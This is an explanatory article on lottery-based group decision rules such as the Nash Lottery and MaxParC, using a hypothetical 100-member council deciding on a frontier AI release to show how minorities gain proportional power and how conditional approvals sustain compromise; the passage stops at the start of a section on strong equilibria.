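# Lottery-based decision rules and minority vetoes over the deployment of AI systems

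## Why would a minority need more than a vote on whether an AI system is released?

Most common voting rules let a majority decide and use chance only to break ties. Under a lottery-based rule, the ballots set each option's probability of winning, and a draw then picks the winner. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, study these rules because they can give every group, including minorities, influence over the decision in proportion to its share of the voters. Two of these rules, the Nash Lottery and MaxParC (Maximal Partial Consensus), also give voters a reason to agree on a compromise.

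Lottery-based decision rules and minority vetoes respond to an old complaint about majorities. A group with 49% of the seats in a council may have no influence over what the council does, because the other 51% can pass any measure if they vote as a bloc. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) cites the US Senate, where polarisation has limited what the minority party can achieve even though it has typically held more than 40% of the seats. A graver example in the paper is Sri Lanka, where majority voting encouraged parties to outbid one another along ethnic lines, which led to conflict with the Tamil minority.

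The same complaint would arise if many parties had to decide together whether to release a frontier AI system, one of the most capable of its day. Release, or deployment, means making the system available for use, whether to everyone, to vetted users or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Stakeholders are the people and bodies with a recognised vote. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) would include the general public among them, and it lists deployment among the decisions that stakeholders could make collectively. *Resourced Authority* (2026) models joint control over an AI agent already in use. In its model, people who benefit from the agent pay into an authorisation market, people it harms pay into a halt market, and the agent holds none of the currency. In practice, outsiders at most laboratories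 can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), although Third Way's *Check Before Launch* treats a standing US government veto over releases as already in place.

Suppose, though, that stakeholders did get a vote. For a minority among them, the vote might be worth nothing.

### Seats and power

Any such vote starts from a menu, a list of mutually exclusive options from which the group must choose one. In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) require every option to be feasible, meaning that the group could carry it out without breaking the law or violating basic rights. They also assume that the menu is complete before voting starts. Depending on the voting rule, a ballot may be a single name, a ranking, a set of approvals or a rating for each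 option.

The status quo, which is whatever holds if nobody decides anything, can have a large advantage. *Sociophysics* (2008), a review of mathematical models of voting, includes a hierarchy in which groups of four choose representatives, who form new groups of four and choose again, up to the top. If a group ties two-two, the party in power stays in power. This rule raises the support a challenger needs at the bottom of the hierarchy from about half to more than 77%.

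Proportional representation determines who sits on a council, but a majority vote can cancel the effect of proportional seats. *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) gives the simple example of a parliament where one party has 55% of the seats and its rival has 45%. The larger party has all the power, although it has only ten percentage points more of the seats. Voting theorists call the larger party the "dictator" and the smaller one the "dummy".

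In Życzkowski and Słomczyński's next example, four parties, A, B, C and D, hold 42, 24, 20 and 14 seats out of 100. They measure each party's power with the Banzhaf index, which counts the winning coalitions that would lose if that party left and expresses the count as a share of the total for all parties. Party A scores 50%, and each of the others scores about 16.7%, despite their different sizes. Party B then breaks up, with half of its members joining A and the rest dividing equally between C and D. A now has 54 seats, C has 26 and D has 20. Although C has gained six seats, its index falls to zero because A has a majority on its own.

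The Council of the European Economic Community once gave a member a vote that could never change an outcome. From 1958 to 1973, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A measure needed 12 of the 17 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other members cast exactly 11 in favour. This was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Luxembourg therefore had no power, even though it looked overrepresented, with a quarter of Germany's votes and about one two-hundredth of its population (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025, *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*).

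The Banzhaf index treats all coalitions as equally likely, which they seldom are. Heitzig and colleagues use a stricter measure that needs no such assumption. A group's **effective power** is the winning probability that the group can guarantee to an option of its choice, however the others vote. Two definitions follow from it:

- A rule is **majoritarian** if any group of more than half the voters can make its option win for certain. Effective power is then zero for every group below one half and 100% for every group above it.
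- A rule provides **proportional power** if a group with a given share of the voters can guarantee its option at least that share of the winning probability. In symbols, any *m* voters out of *N* must have a way of filling in their ballots that gives their option a chance of at least *m*/*N*, whatever the remaining *N* − *m* voters do.

Most of the familiar voting rules are majoritarian by this test. Heitzig and colleagues list plurality voting (one vote each, most votes wins), approval voting, range voting (the highest total rating wins), instant-runoff voting and every rule that elects the option that beats each rival head to head.

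A group with zero effective power can still have influence. In the parliament with 42, 24, 20 and 14 seats, no party can force anything alone, so all four have zero effective power, yet each can bargain its way into a coalition. Effective power measures what a group can count on when nobody will bargain with it, which is the situation of a minority facing a solid majority.

No rule can give groups power in proportion to their size without using chance. Suppose a council splits 55 to 45 between two options. Without chance, each option's probability of winning is either zero or one, so guaranteeing the smaller group's option at least a 45% probability would mean guaranteeing that it wins. The larger group's option would also be guaranteed to win, and they cannot both win.

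Bachmann and colleagues define proportionality over many decisions, where a group with x% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least x% of those decisions. A council that votes every week could approach that standard by giving extra weight to voters who have often lost, as in Perpetual Voting, a scheme that Heitzig and colleagues mention. A single decision about one AI system can't be divided this way, but a lottery can give each group a proportional chance of winning it.

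### A veto for each party, or consensus

Councils that worry about their minorities usually either give each party a veto or keep talking until everyone consents. The veto works like the rocket launch that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, where any station can hold the rocket by answering "no-go". Both methods favour parties that like the status quo. A release needs everyone's agreement, so a party that wants no release can get its way without winning a vote, by rejecting every other option.

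A veto over a rocket launch deliberately favors delay, because a day's delay does little harm compared with an explosion. A council on AI might also want to favor delay, but its veto would then protect the minority that opposes release, not minorities in general. A faction that wanted a limited release could use the veto only to block other people's plans, not to secure its own. A deadline for talks doesn't solve the problem either. If the council falls back on a majority vote when time runs out, the majority only has to wait, as Heitzig and colleagues observe.

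### A council of 100 voters

An invented example puts numbers on all this. Its structure follows a test case of Heitzig and colleagues, who wrote about group decisions in general and not about AI. A council of 100 voters must decide what happens to a new frontier system. The menu has five options:

- **R**: general release.
- **L**: release to vetted users only.
- **N**: no release, which is the status quo.
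- **Y**: staged release with monitoring.
- **Z**: staged release with an outside audit and a rollback condition, under which the developer must withdraw the system if agreed warning signs appear.

The voters fall into three factions. The table shows how each faction ranks the options and how much each option is worth to one of its members, with a favourite worth 1. The zeros stand for values close to zero, so a faction can still rank the options it dislikes.

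| Faction | Voters | Ranking, best to worst | R | L | N | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 55 | R, Y, Z, L, N | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| F2 | 25 | L, Y, Z, N, R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| F3 | 20 | N, Z, L, Y, R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total value to all voters | 100 | | 55 | 25 | 20 | 72 | 80 |

Under plurality voting, F1 gives its 55 votes to R. F2 and F3 have only 45 votes between them, so R wins even if they unite behind L or Z. F1's effective power is therefore 100%, and F2 and F3 have none, separately or combined.

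A more detailed ballot does not help minority voters. Under range voting, where voters rate each option from 0 to 100, honest voters would elect Z with 8,000 points against 7,200 for Y and 5,500 for R. But F1 prefers R, and its members can guarantee that R wins by rating it 100 and everything else 0. R still gets 5,500 points, while Z gets only 4,500 even if every voter in F2 and F3 rates it 100.

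Majority rule is working as intended here. The majority criterion, which Bachmann and colleagues include among the major standards of social choice theory, requires an option to win if it is the favourite of a strict majority. A defender of majority rule can fairly say that 55 people wanted R and got it. The bottom row of the table shows the drawback. If F1 accepted Z in place of R, its members would lose 0.2 points each, or 11 in total, and the other 45 voters would gain 36 in total, but majority rule gives F1 no reason to consider the exchange. This comparison assumes that a point is worth the same to every voter, which is open to challenge.

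The Borda count, a well-known rule, does deny F1 its certain win. It gives an option four points for each first place on a five-option ballot, three for each second place, and so on down to zero. With honest rankings, Y wins with 260 points, ahead of R and Z with 220 each. F1 also cannot guarantee a win for R by changing its rankings. F1 can give R at most 220 points and must give the other four options 330 points in total, so at least one of them gets 83 or more. If F2 and F3 both rank that option first and R last, they add 180 points to its total and it beats R.

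*Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) counts Borda among only three rules that combine relatively low majority power with high veto power, and credits them with protecting minorities for that reason. According to Heitzig and colleagues, however, a group with two-thirds of the voters can force its option under Borda. F1 and F2 together make up 80% of this council, so they can impose Y on F3 whenever they cooperate, and F3's effective power is still zero. Borda raises the share needed to force an option from one half to two-thirds, but a group below that share still cannot guarantee its favourite any chance of winning.

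Under proportional power, by contrast, F1 could guarantee R a 55% chance, F2 could guarantee L 25%, and F3 could guarantee N 20%. That is fairer to the smaller factions, but at first glance it seems an unattractive way to decide about a frontier AI system, because it would leave a lot to luck and pass over Z, the one option that all three factions rate highly.

Strategic voting could also undermine protections for minorities. *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for stakeholders to govern language models jointly, acknowledges that its method of weighting them assumes rational behaviour and may overlook power dynamics and strategic manipulation. Both could be common in a council deciding on a real release. The case for lottery-based rules therefore depends on what F2 and F3 would gain, compared with a majority vote, from a lottery or from an approval that takes effect only if enough other voters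 approve too. It also depends on whether that gain would survive once factions vote strategically, or once F3 tries to block everything except N.

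## How does a random draw give each group power in proportion to its size?

The simplest rule that gives each group proportional power is **Random Ballot**. Every voter writes down one option, an official draws one ballot at random, and the option on that ballot wins. If all 20 members of F3 write N, 20 of the council's 100 ballots name N, and N has a 20% chance of winning. The other 80 voters can't lower that chance, because they can't change F3's ballots.

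Heitzig and colleagues compare rules by plotting a group's effective power against its size. For majoritarian rules the graph is a step at one half, and for Random Ballot it is a straight diagonal line. In a council of 100 using Random Ballot, each extra member adds one percentage point of power, whether the group grows from 5 to 6 or from 50 to 51.

Some random rules don't give groups power in proportion to their size. Heitzig and colleagues consider one called "first to get two", in which the official draws ballots until two name the same option. Against a united opposition, a group with share *s* of the voters then wins with probability *s*²(3 − 2*s*), which follows an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. F3, with 20% of the voters, could count on only about a 10% chance of winning, while F1, with 55%, would have a chance of more than 57%. A designer who wanted something between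 majority rule and proportional power could choose a rule of this kind.

A serious flaw of Random Ballot is that nobody has a reason to vote for a compromise. If every council member votes only for their favourite, the result is the **benchmark lottery**, which selects R with probability 55%, L with 25% and N with 20%. It is worth 0.55 to each member of F1, 0.25 to each member of F2 and 0.20 to each member of F3. All of them would do better with Z, which is worth 0.8 to everyone. But a member of F1 who votes for Z instead of R moves one percentage point of probability from an option worth 1 to an option worth 0.8, and so loses 0.002 whatever the others do. Members of F2 and F3 lose the same amount if they switch from their own favourites to Z.

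Heitzig and Simmons call an option a potential consensus if all voters, or some group of them, would prefer it to the benchmark lottery, in which one randomly drawn voter chooses. Z is a potential consensus for the whole council. Y is one for F1 and F2, because if they put their combined 80% of the probability on Y, the result would be worth 0.72 to each of their members. A better rule would keep each group's power proportional to its size and also select Y or Z.

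### The Nash Lottery

The **Nash Lottery** asks each voter to rate every option from 0 to 100. Any lottery over the options then has an expected rating for each voter, which is the average of that voter's ratings weighted by the options' probabilities. If voter *i* rates option *x* at *r*(*i*, *x*) and the option wins with probability *p*(*x*), the expected rating is

*e*(*i*) = Σ *r*(*i*, *x*) · *p*(*x*), summed over all options *x*.

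The rule picks the lottery that maximizes the sum of ln *e*(*i*) over all voters. An official then draws the winner from that lottery.

Without the logarithm, this rule would be range voting. A plain sum of expected ratings rises at a constant rate as probability moves towards the option with the highest total, so the best lottery gives that option all the probability, except in a tie. The logarithm gives more weight to gains for voters whose expected ratings are low. Raising one voter's expected rating from 10 to 20 adds as much to the sum as raising another's from 40 to 80, and an expected rating of zero makes the sum minus infinity. Making R certain to win would leave 45 council members at or near zero, and no benefit to F1 could make up for that.

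The idea comes from bargaining theory. Maximising a sum of logarithms is the same as maximising a product, and *Funding Public Projects* (2020) traces the product of utilities to John Nash's 1950 solution for two parties who must agree on a deal. Researchers have since used it to divide goods that cannot be split, elect committees and allocate public budgets. Heitzig and colleagues treat winning probability as another thing to divide, and they describe the result as automatic bargaining, since the count produces a deal from the factions' ratings without any haggling.

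Finding the best lottery usually takes a computer, but there is a simple test for whether a given lottery is the best one. It follows from an inequality that Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, use for voters who merely like or dislike each option, and it works for ratings as well. For each option, take each faction's share of the voters, multiply it by the faction's rating of that option, divide by the faction's expected rating under the lottery, and add up the results:

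Σ share × rating of *x* ÷ expected rating ≤ 1, for every option *x*.

If an option scores above 1, shifting a little probability to it would increase the sum of logarithms, so the lottery isn't the best one. If no option scores above 1, no small shift helps, and because the logarithm is concave, no large shift helps either. In the best lottery, every option with a positive chance of winning scores exactly 1.

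The benchmark lottery fails this test badly on the full menu. The expected ratings are 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, equal to the factions' shares, so the two cancel and Z scores 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4. The next table gives the scores for the lotteries that pass, assuming voters rate the options at their true worth.

| Option | Full menu: Z wins for certain | Without Z: Y 80%, N 20% | Without Y and Z: R 55%, L 25%, N 20% |
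|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1 |
| L | 0.31 | 0.35 | 1 |
| N | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0.90 | 1 | not on the menu |
| Z | 1 | not on the menu | not on the menu |

With all the options available, Z is certain to win, so no draw is needed. Y comes closest to challenging it, with 0.55 × 0.9 ÷ 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 0.9. If the council couldn't agree on an audit and removed Z, F1 and F2 would combine their shares to give Y an 80% chance, and F3 would keep its 20% chance of no release. The Nash Lottery gives the same odds as Random Ballot only when no compromise exists.

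Z can win without strong support from F3. With the other ratings fixed, N would get a chance only if F3 rated Z below 0.20, the value of the benchmark lottery to F3.

### Why the logarithm?

The test also shows why the Nash Lottery gives groups proportional power. Suppose a group with share *s* of the voters rates one option at 100 and everything else at 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group's expected rating is that option's winning probability, *p*. The group contributes *s*/*p* to the option's score, and the other voters can only add to it. Since the score can't exceed 1, *p* must be at least *s*.

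Only the logarithm does this. Suppose three groups with shares *a*, *b* and *c* each rate only their own favourite above zero, and a rule maximises the sum of some function *f* of voters' expected ratings. Moving a little probability towards a group's favourite increases the sum in proportion to the group's share times the slope of *f* at its expected rating. At the best lottery these gains must be equal, or shifting probability between favourites would increase the sum. For each favourite to win with a probability equal to its group's share, the share times the slope at that share must therefore be the same for all three groups, whatever their sizes. This requires the slope at any share *s* to be proportional to 1/*s*, which makes *f* the logarithm. Heitzig and Simmons argue from only two groups, which isn't quite enough, because ln *s* + *s* − *s*²/2 also meets the condition when the shares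 are *s* and 1 − *s*, though it fails with three groups.

The logarithm also removes the need to assume that a point is worth the same to every voter. If a voter doubles all of their ratings, the sum of logarithms rises by ln 2 for every lottery, so the best lottery stays the same. The result depends only on the ratios between each voter's own ratings.

Where a group sets zero on its rating scale does matter, though. Suppose that only R, L and N are available and that F3 rates R and L at 0.5 each instead of 0. N's chance then falls from 20% to 0%, while R gets 68.75% and L gets 31.25%. This happens because F3 has stated that it would be half satisfied with either release, and the count uses its ratings as given. A group can secure proportional power by how it votes, but it can also lose that power by rating other options generously.

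### What is a fair share?

Effective power concerns what a group can force. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin ask a different question: what does a group receive when its members simply report what they like? In their model each voter likes or dislikes each option, and a voter's utility is the total probability of the options that the voter likes. They define four guarantees:

- **Individual fair share:** each of *n* voters gets a utility of at least 1/*n*.
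- **Unanimous fair share:** if a group's members all like exactly the same options, each of them gets a utility at least equal to the group's share of the voters.
- **Average fair share:** if a group's members all like at least one option in common, their average utility is at least equal to the group's share.
- **Core fair share:** no group could take its own share of the probability, spend it on a lottery of its choice, and leave all its members at least as well off and some better off, even if the remaining probability were worth nothing to them.

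The council example shows how much these guarantees differ. Suppose Z is no longer an option, F1 likes R and Y, F2 likes L and Y, and F3 likes only N. The benchmark lottery satisfies unanimous fair share because the factions get 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20. But F1 and F2 both like Y and together make up 80% of the council, so average fair share entitles their members to an average of 0.8. The benchmark lottery gives them about 0.46. It also fails core fair share, because every member of the two factions would be better off if they put their combined 80% on Y. The only lottery that satisfies average fair share here gives Y 80% and N 20%, which matches the Nash Lottery's earlier result from ratings.

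Few rules provide all four guarantees. The table uses results from *Fair mixing*. *Fair Mixing and participatory democracy* (Moulin, 2024) also summarises them. The egalitarian rule in the table raises the utility of the worst-off voter as far as possible, then that of the next worst-off, and so on. Random Priority puts the voters in a random order and lets each in turn strike off the options they dislike, as long as something they like remains.

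| Rule | Individual | Unanimous | Average | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | no | no | no | no |
| Egalitarian rule | yes | no | no | no |
| Random Priority | yes | yes | no | no |
| Conditional Utilitarian Rule | yes | yes | no | no |
| Nash rule | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Approval voting can leave a minority with nothing. The egalitarian rule protects every individual but ignores how large each faction is, so if each faction liked only its favourite, R, L and N would each get a one-third chance. F3's 20 voters would then count for as much as F1's 55, which is hard to defend as fairness between groups.

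The two rules in the middle of the table take account of group size but can miss a compromise within a group. *Fair mixing* and Moulin's slides both use an example with five voters, two of whom like option *a*. As 40% of the voters, these two are entitled to an average utility of 0.4 under average fair share. The Conditional Utilitarian Rule, which is part of MaxParC, gives them 0.3, because each of them also likes another option with as many supporters as *a*, and the rule splits their probability between the tied options. The Nash rule puts 40% on *a* and 60% on an option that the other three voters all like.

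In *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes*, Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024) describe the Nash rule as the only rule known to satisfy both average and core fair share. The rule is somewhat vulnerable to strategic voting, but Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) prove in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* that a false ballot can at most double a voter's utility.

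*Fair mixing* also shows that when voters are polarised into camps that like none of each other's options, the Nash rule gives each camp a share of the probability proportional to its size, and the camp's own preferences determine how that share is divided. Without Z as an option, the council is polarised in this way. F1 and F2 settle on Y for their share, and F3 cannot affect that choice.

### A draw, a timetable or a budget

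The percentages in what Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin call a mixture can be chances in a draw, but the same mathematics works if they are shares of time or money. For example, a club can meet at different hours in different weeks to suit members with different schedules, and a city can divide funds between a library, a sports centre and a concert hall.

When a budget is divided, a minority that makes up 20% of the voters sees 20% of the money go to something it likes, but in a draw it has a 20% chance of getting its way and an 80% chance of getting nothing. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues point out that people who decide by lottery have a reason to want as little randomness as possible, which tends to conflict with the fairness guarantees because these spread the shares out.

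None of these authors considers AI releases, where only some options could be shared between factions. A council could divide a budget for safety testing in proportion to its factions, and it could open access for vetted users in some months and close it in others. It couldn't release downloadable weights for only 55% of the year, because people would keep their copies. The council would therefore have to choose between R, L and N by a draw, unless the factions agreed on something like Y or Z.

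### Drawbacks of the Nash Lottery

Heitzig and colleagues know of no way to work out the Nash Lottery with pen and paper. The council's numbers are unusually simple. In general, the best probabilities can be irrational numbers, which a computer can only approximate, as Aziz, Lederer and colleagues note. The approximation is harmless, since nobody would notice an error in the tenth decimal place. Trust is a harder problem, because a faction that has just lost a draw might reasonably want to know where its odds came from. A computer can easily check the result with the test above, but checking it by hand is tedious and unlikely to convince a layperson.

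The Nash Lottery can also react strangely when a voter raises one option's rating, by giving a better chance to another option that the same voter rated at zero. Heitzig and colleagues give an example with two voters and three options. The first voter rates options A, B and C at 1/2, 1/6 and 0, and the second rates them at 0, 3/4 and 1. The lottery gives A a 25% chance, B 75% and C 0%. If the first voter raises A's rating to 1 and changes nothing else, B's chance falls to 0%, and A and C get 50% each.

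Only the ratios between a voter's ratings count. B was worth a third as much as A on the voter's first ballot and a sixth as much on the second. Raising A therefore had the same effect as lowering B. The compromise then lacked enough support, so each voter's favourite got half the probability.

Changes to the menu can have similar effects. If C is removed after the change, A's chance falls from 50% to 40%, so A was better off with a rival on the menu. In a real council, this would give factions another reason to fight over what goes on the menu.

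Heitzig and colleagues conjecture that raising an option's rating never reduces its chance of winning. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues report from earlier work that under the Nash rule, an option can lose probability when one more voter approves it. This appears to refute the conjecture, because an approval ballot is a ratings ballot that uses only 0 and 100.

The Nash Lottery leaves more to chance than MaxParC does. Heitzig and Simmons analyse a case with two factions of equal size, each with its own favourite, and a compromise that both can accept. If both factions rate the compromise at 50 or more, it wins for certain. If one rates it at 70 and the other at 40, its chance drops to five in six, and the second faction's favourite gets the remaining sixth. With the same ratings, MaxParC would elect the compromise for certain, because every voter rated it above zero.

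## How do conditional approvals turn a draw into a compromise?

The Nash Lottery calculates a compromise between the factions from their ratings, in a way that few voters could follow. Under MaxParC, voters arrange the compromise themselves. Each voter can promise to support it if enough others do, and counting the promises takes little more than sorting the ballots. The last step of the count comes from an older rule, the Conditional Utilitarian Rule, and MaxParC adds the conditions to fix a flaw in that rule.

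### Free-riding on a compromise

Under the **Conditional Utilitarian Rule**, each voter approves as many options as they like. An official draws one ballot at random, and the winner is the option approved on that ballot that has the most approvals across the whole council. As under Random Ballot, the voter whose ballot is drawn always gets an option they approve, but the other voters' approvals determine which one.

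The rule goes back to *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* (Duddy, 2015), which looked for rules that give every part of the electorate, for instance a social class or an ethnic minority, a fair chance of an outcome that pleases at least one of its members. If a council has more than four voters and more than three options, no rule can combine this guarantee with efficiency, strategyproofness and equal treatment of voters and options.

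Suppose every council member approves their own favourite and Z. Z then has 100 approvals, R has 55, L has 25 and N has 20. Z wins whichever ballot the official draws, and everyone gets 0.8.

If F2's members cross Z off their ballots, Z still has 75 approvals, more than any other option, so the 75 ballots from F1 and F3 still elect it. F2's 25 ballots now elect L. F2's expected value rises to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.85, while the expected values of F1 and F3 drop to 0.60. Heitzig and colleagues compare Z to a public good that F1 contributes to by giving up votes for R, and that F2 enjoys without contributing.

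The same move would give F1 0.91 and F3 0.84. If all three factions stop approving Z, the benchmark lottery returns and they get 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20. They can also reach that result one at a time if the rule splits ties evenly. Once F2 has stopped, F1 gains by stopping too (0.63 instead of 0.60), and then so does F3 (0.20 instead of 0.18). If F1 stops first, however, F2 and F3 each get 0.36 if both continue to approve Z, and either would get less by stopping. R then has a 55% chance and Z has 45%, so F1, the majority, gets its 0.91 at the expense of the two minorities.

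In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues prove that the Conditional Utilitarian Rule is strategyproof, meaning that no single voter ever gains by voting untruthfully, but they assume that a voter simply likes or dislikes each option. Such a voter's own ballot already elects something the voter likes, and hiding a liked option can only make other people's ballots less likely to elect that option. If F2's members liked L and Z equally, they would gain nothing by swapping one for the other. They can gain when they like both but prefer L.

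When voters have such simple preferences, the rule gives them at least as much total utility as Random Priority does. Aziz and colleagues also put a limit on how inefficient the rule can be. With 100 voters, their formula implies that no other lottery could double every voter's utility at once. The free-rider problem comes from graded preferences, which a council on AI would surely have.

### A consensus vote with a lottery behind it

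In 2007, Heitzig asked an email list on election methods which rule would elect the compromise in a case like this one, even if voters were strategic. As Heitzig and Simmons recall, it soon became obvious that no rule without chance would work, but several lotteries would.

Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, worked out the simplest of these rules. Every voter fills in two ballots, one naming a proposed consensus and one naming a favourite. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, an official draws one of the favourite ballots at random, and the option on it wins.

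In their first example, six of ten people prefer the status quo, four prefer a motion, and all ten like an amended motion almost as much as their favourite. If failure to agree means that the status quo stays or that the majority decides, the six do best by blocking the amended motion. If it means Random Ballot, blocking carries a 40% risk of the original motion, so the amended motion looks much better to them.

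The same reasoning works for the council when Z is an option. All 100 members propose Z, and if any faction refuses, the decision reverts to the benchmark lottery. F2 would get 0.25 instead of 0.8 by refusing, so it has no reason to free-ride.

Heitzig and Simmons prove a general version of this for cases where at least one option is ranked below the benchmark lottery by nobody and above it by somebody. Voters have no reason to misstate their favourites on the second ballot. If they are honest there, the only voting plans that no group would want to abandon are those that elect one such option or a mixture of them, and whose result cannot be improved for one voter without making another worse off.

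This rule's weakness is that it requires complete agreement. If Z isn't an option, F3 will never propose Y, so F1 and F2 gain nothing by proposing it together. All three factions return to the benchmark lottery, even though 80 of the 100 voters would rather combine their chances on Y.

The paper offers two variants. In the first, voters also rate the options, and an official draws one of the consensus proposals. That proposal wins if every voter's ratings put it at least level with the lottery of favourites, so unanimity is still required. Voters have no reason to falsify these ratings, but they may now gain by naming a more extreme favourite, which makes the lottery look worse to the others.

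The second variant comes closer to MaxParC. Each voter sets a threshold above 50%, which is the share of voters who must join a compromise before they will. They also mark the compromises they could accept, the one they prefer and their overall favourite. Counting the ballots then identifies the largest group whose members' demands are all compatible. If the official draws a ballot from that group, the ballot's preferred compromise wins, and otherwise the ballot's favourite wins. With a threshold of 80%, F1 and F2 could give Y an 80% chance.

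This variant sometimes leaves more to chance than it needs to. In an example with ten voters, nine would accept either of two compromises, C and D. Six of them prefer D, three prefer C, and the tenth voter insists on B. D then has a 60% chance, C 30% and B 10%. The draw between C and D protects nobody, since all nine prefer either one to the benchmark lottery.

Heitzig and Simmons also suggest that a group could require a small minimum level of support before an option enters the lottery, to filter out options it considers dangerous. A council on AI might want such a filter, but it would exclude options with too few supporters, whether or not they were dangerous. A 30% threshold would remove L and N from the draw and leave R.

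### How MaxParC counts the ballots

Under **MaxParC**, voters give each option a **conditional approval** by rating it from 0 to 100. A rating of *r* means "I approve this option if strictly less than *r* percent of all voters do not approve it", so 0 means never and 100 means always. For example, a voter who rates Y at 21 will approve it only if fewer than 21% of all voters don't.

The count has four steps:

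1. For each option, sort the ballots by their rating of that option, from lowest to highest.
2. Find the first ballot whose rating is higher than the percentage of ballots before it. That voter and everyone later in the order approve the option, and everyone earlier doesn't.
3. Count each option's approvals.
4. Draw one ballot at random. Of the options that its voter approves, the one with the most approvals wins. If several are level, their average ratings break the tie.

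Here is how the second step works for a single option with ten voters:

| Place in the order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 90 | 100 |
| Percentage of ballots before it | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

The fifth ballot is the first whose rating exceeds the percentage of ballots below it, so six voters approve the option and four don't. Everybody's condition holds, because the six approvers all gave ratings above 40 and the other four all gave ratings below 40.

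Heitzig and colleagues took this method from sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model, in which people join a collective action once enough others have. One person's decision to join or leave can lead a series of others to do the same.

The formal definition is short. For *N* voters, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the approvers of an option are the largest set *A* of voters such that

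|*A*|/*N* + *r*(*i*) > 1, for every voter *i* in *A*,

where |*A*| is the number of voters in the set and *r*(*i*) is voter *i*'s rating of the option. Moving |*A*|/*N* to the other side gives back the original promise, because 1 − |*A*|/*N* is the share of voters who don't approve.

MaxParC has to specify the largest set of approvers because more than one set can be consistent with the ratings. If all 100 council members rate Z at 1, it is consistent for everyone to approve Z, since no one is missing and every condition holds. It is also consistent for nobody to approve it, since 100% are missing and every condition fails. MaxParC chooses the first outcome. There is always a single largest set, because extra approvers only make each condition easier to meet, so any two sets that satisfy the conditions can be merged.

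This would not work if voters could set conditions on where others' votes end up, rather than on what others approve. According to Heitzig and colleagues, there might then be several maximal solutions and no convincing way to choose between them.

A voter who ends up approving nothing counts as abstaining, and the official draws from the remaining ballots. The count is quick. The council's 100 ballots would be sorted five times, which a few people could do by hand in front of witnesses. In the ten-voter example with compromises C and D, both would now have nine approvals. The one with the higher average rating would win the tie-break and have a 90% chance of being chosen.

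### The council's ballots

The next table shows ballots that would work well for the council.

| Option | Rating from F1 (55 voters) | Rating from F2 (25 voters) | Rating from F3 (20 voters) | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 100 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| L | 0 | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Y | 21 | 21 | 0 | 80 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

All 100 members approve Z, so whichever ballot the official draws, Z is the most widely approved option on it and wins.

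If the council removes Z from the menu and changes nothing else, Y has the most approvals on the 80 ballots from F1 and F2, and N is the only option that F3 approves. Y therefore wins with probability 80% and N with 20%, as under the Nash Lottery. A rating of 20 for Y would not have been enough, because exactly 20% of the voters don't approve Y and the condition requires that share to be strictly less than the rating.

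Suppose F2 tries to free-ride on Z, as it could under the Conditional Utilitarian Rule. To make its ballots elect L, F2 has to rate both Z and Y at 0. The share of voters who don't approve Z then rises to 25%, far above 1%, so F1 and F3 stop approving it. F1 also stops approving Y, and all the ballots go back to electing their voters' favourites. F2 gets 0.25 instead of 0.8. If it drops only Z and keeps supporting Y, it gets 0.72, which is still less than 0.8.

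| Faction | If everyone supports Z | If it withdraws under the Conditional Utilitarian Rule | If it withdraws under MaxParC |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| F2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| F3 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.20 |

The last column depends on the low ratings for Z. In *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons describe a cautious rule of thumb that would produce much higher ratings. A voter divides the value of the benchmark lottery by the value of the compromise, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100 to get the rating. The voter then approves the compromise only if its chance of winning would be high enough to beat the benchmark lottery even if every other possible winner were worthless. For Z, this gives ratings of about 31 from F1, 69 from F2 and 75 from F3.

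Z still wins with these ratings, but F2 can again gain by free-riding. If F2 withdraws, 25% of the voters don't approve Z, which is below both 31 and 75, so F1 and F3 go on supporting it and F2 gets 0.85. Conditional approvals can deter free-riders, but only if voters set their conditions tightly enough. If everyone rated Z at 10, for example, nine members of F2 could withdraw without consequences and raise their faction's expected value to 0.818, but a tenth withdrawal would end the agreement. Tight conditions also make the agreement fragile, because with ratings of 1 a single hold-out would break the consensus.

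### Why no group gains by withdrawing

Heitzig and colleagues prove two results about **strong equilibria** with ballots like these. A strong equilibrium is a set of ballots from which no group of voters can gain by changing its ballots together. In the proofs, they treat each of the three factions as one player that chooses all its members' ballots, so the only groups they consider are single factions and alliances of factions.

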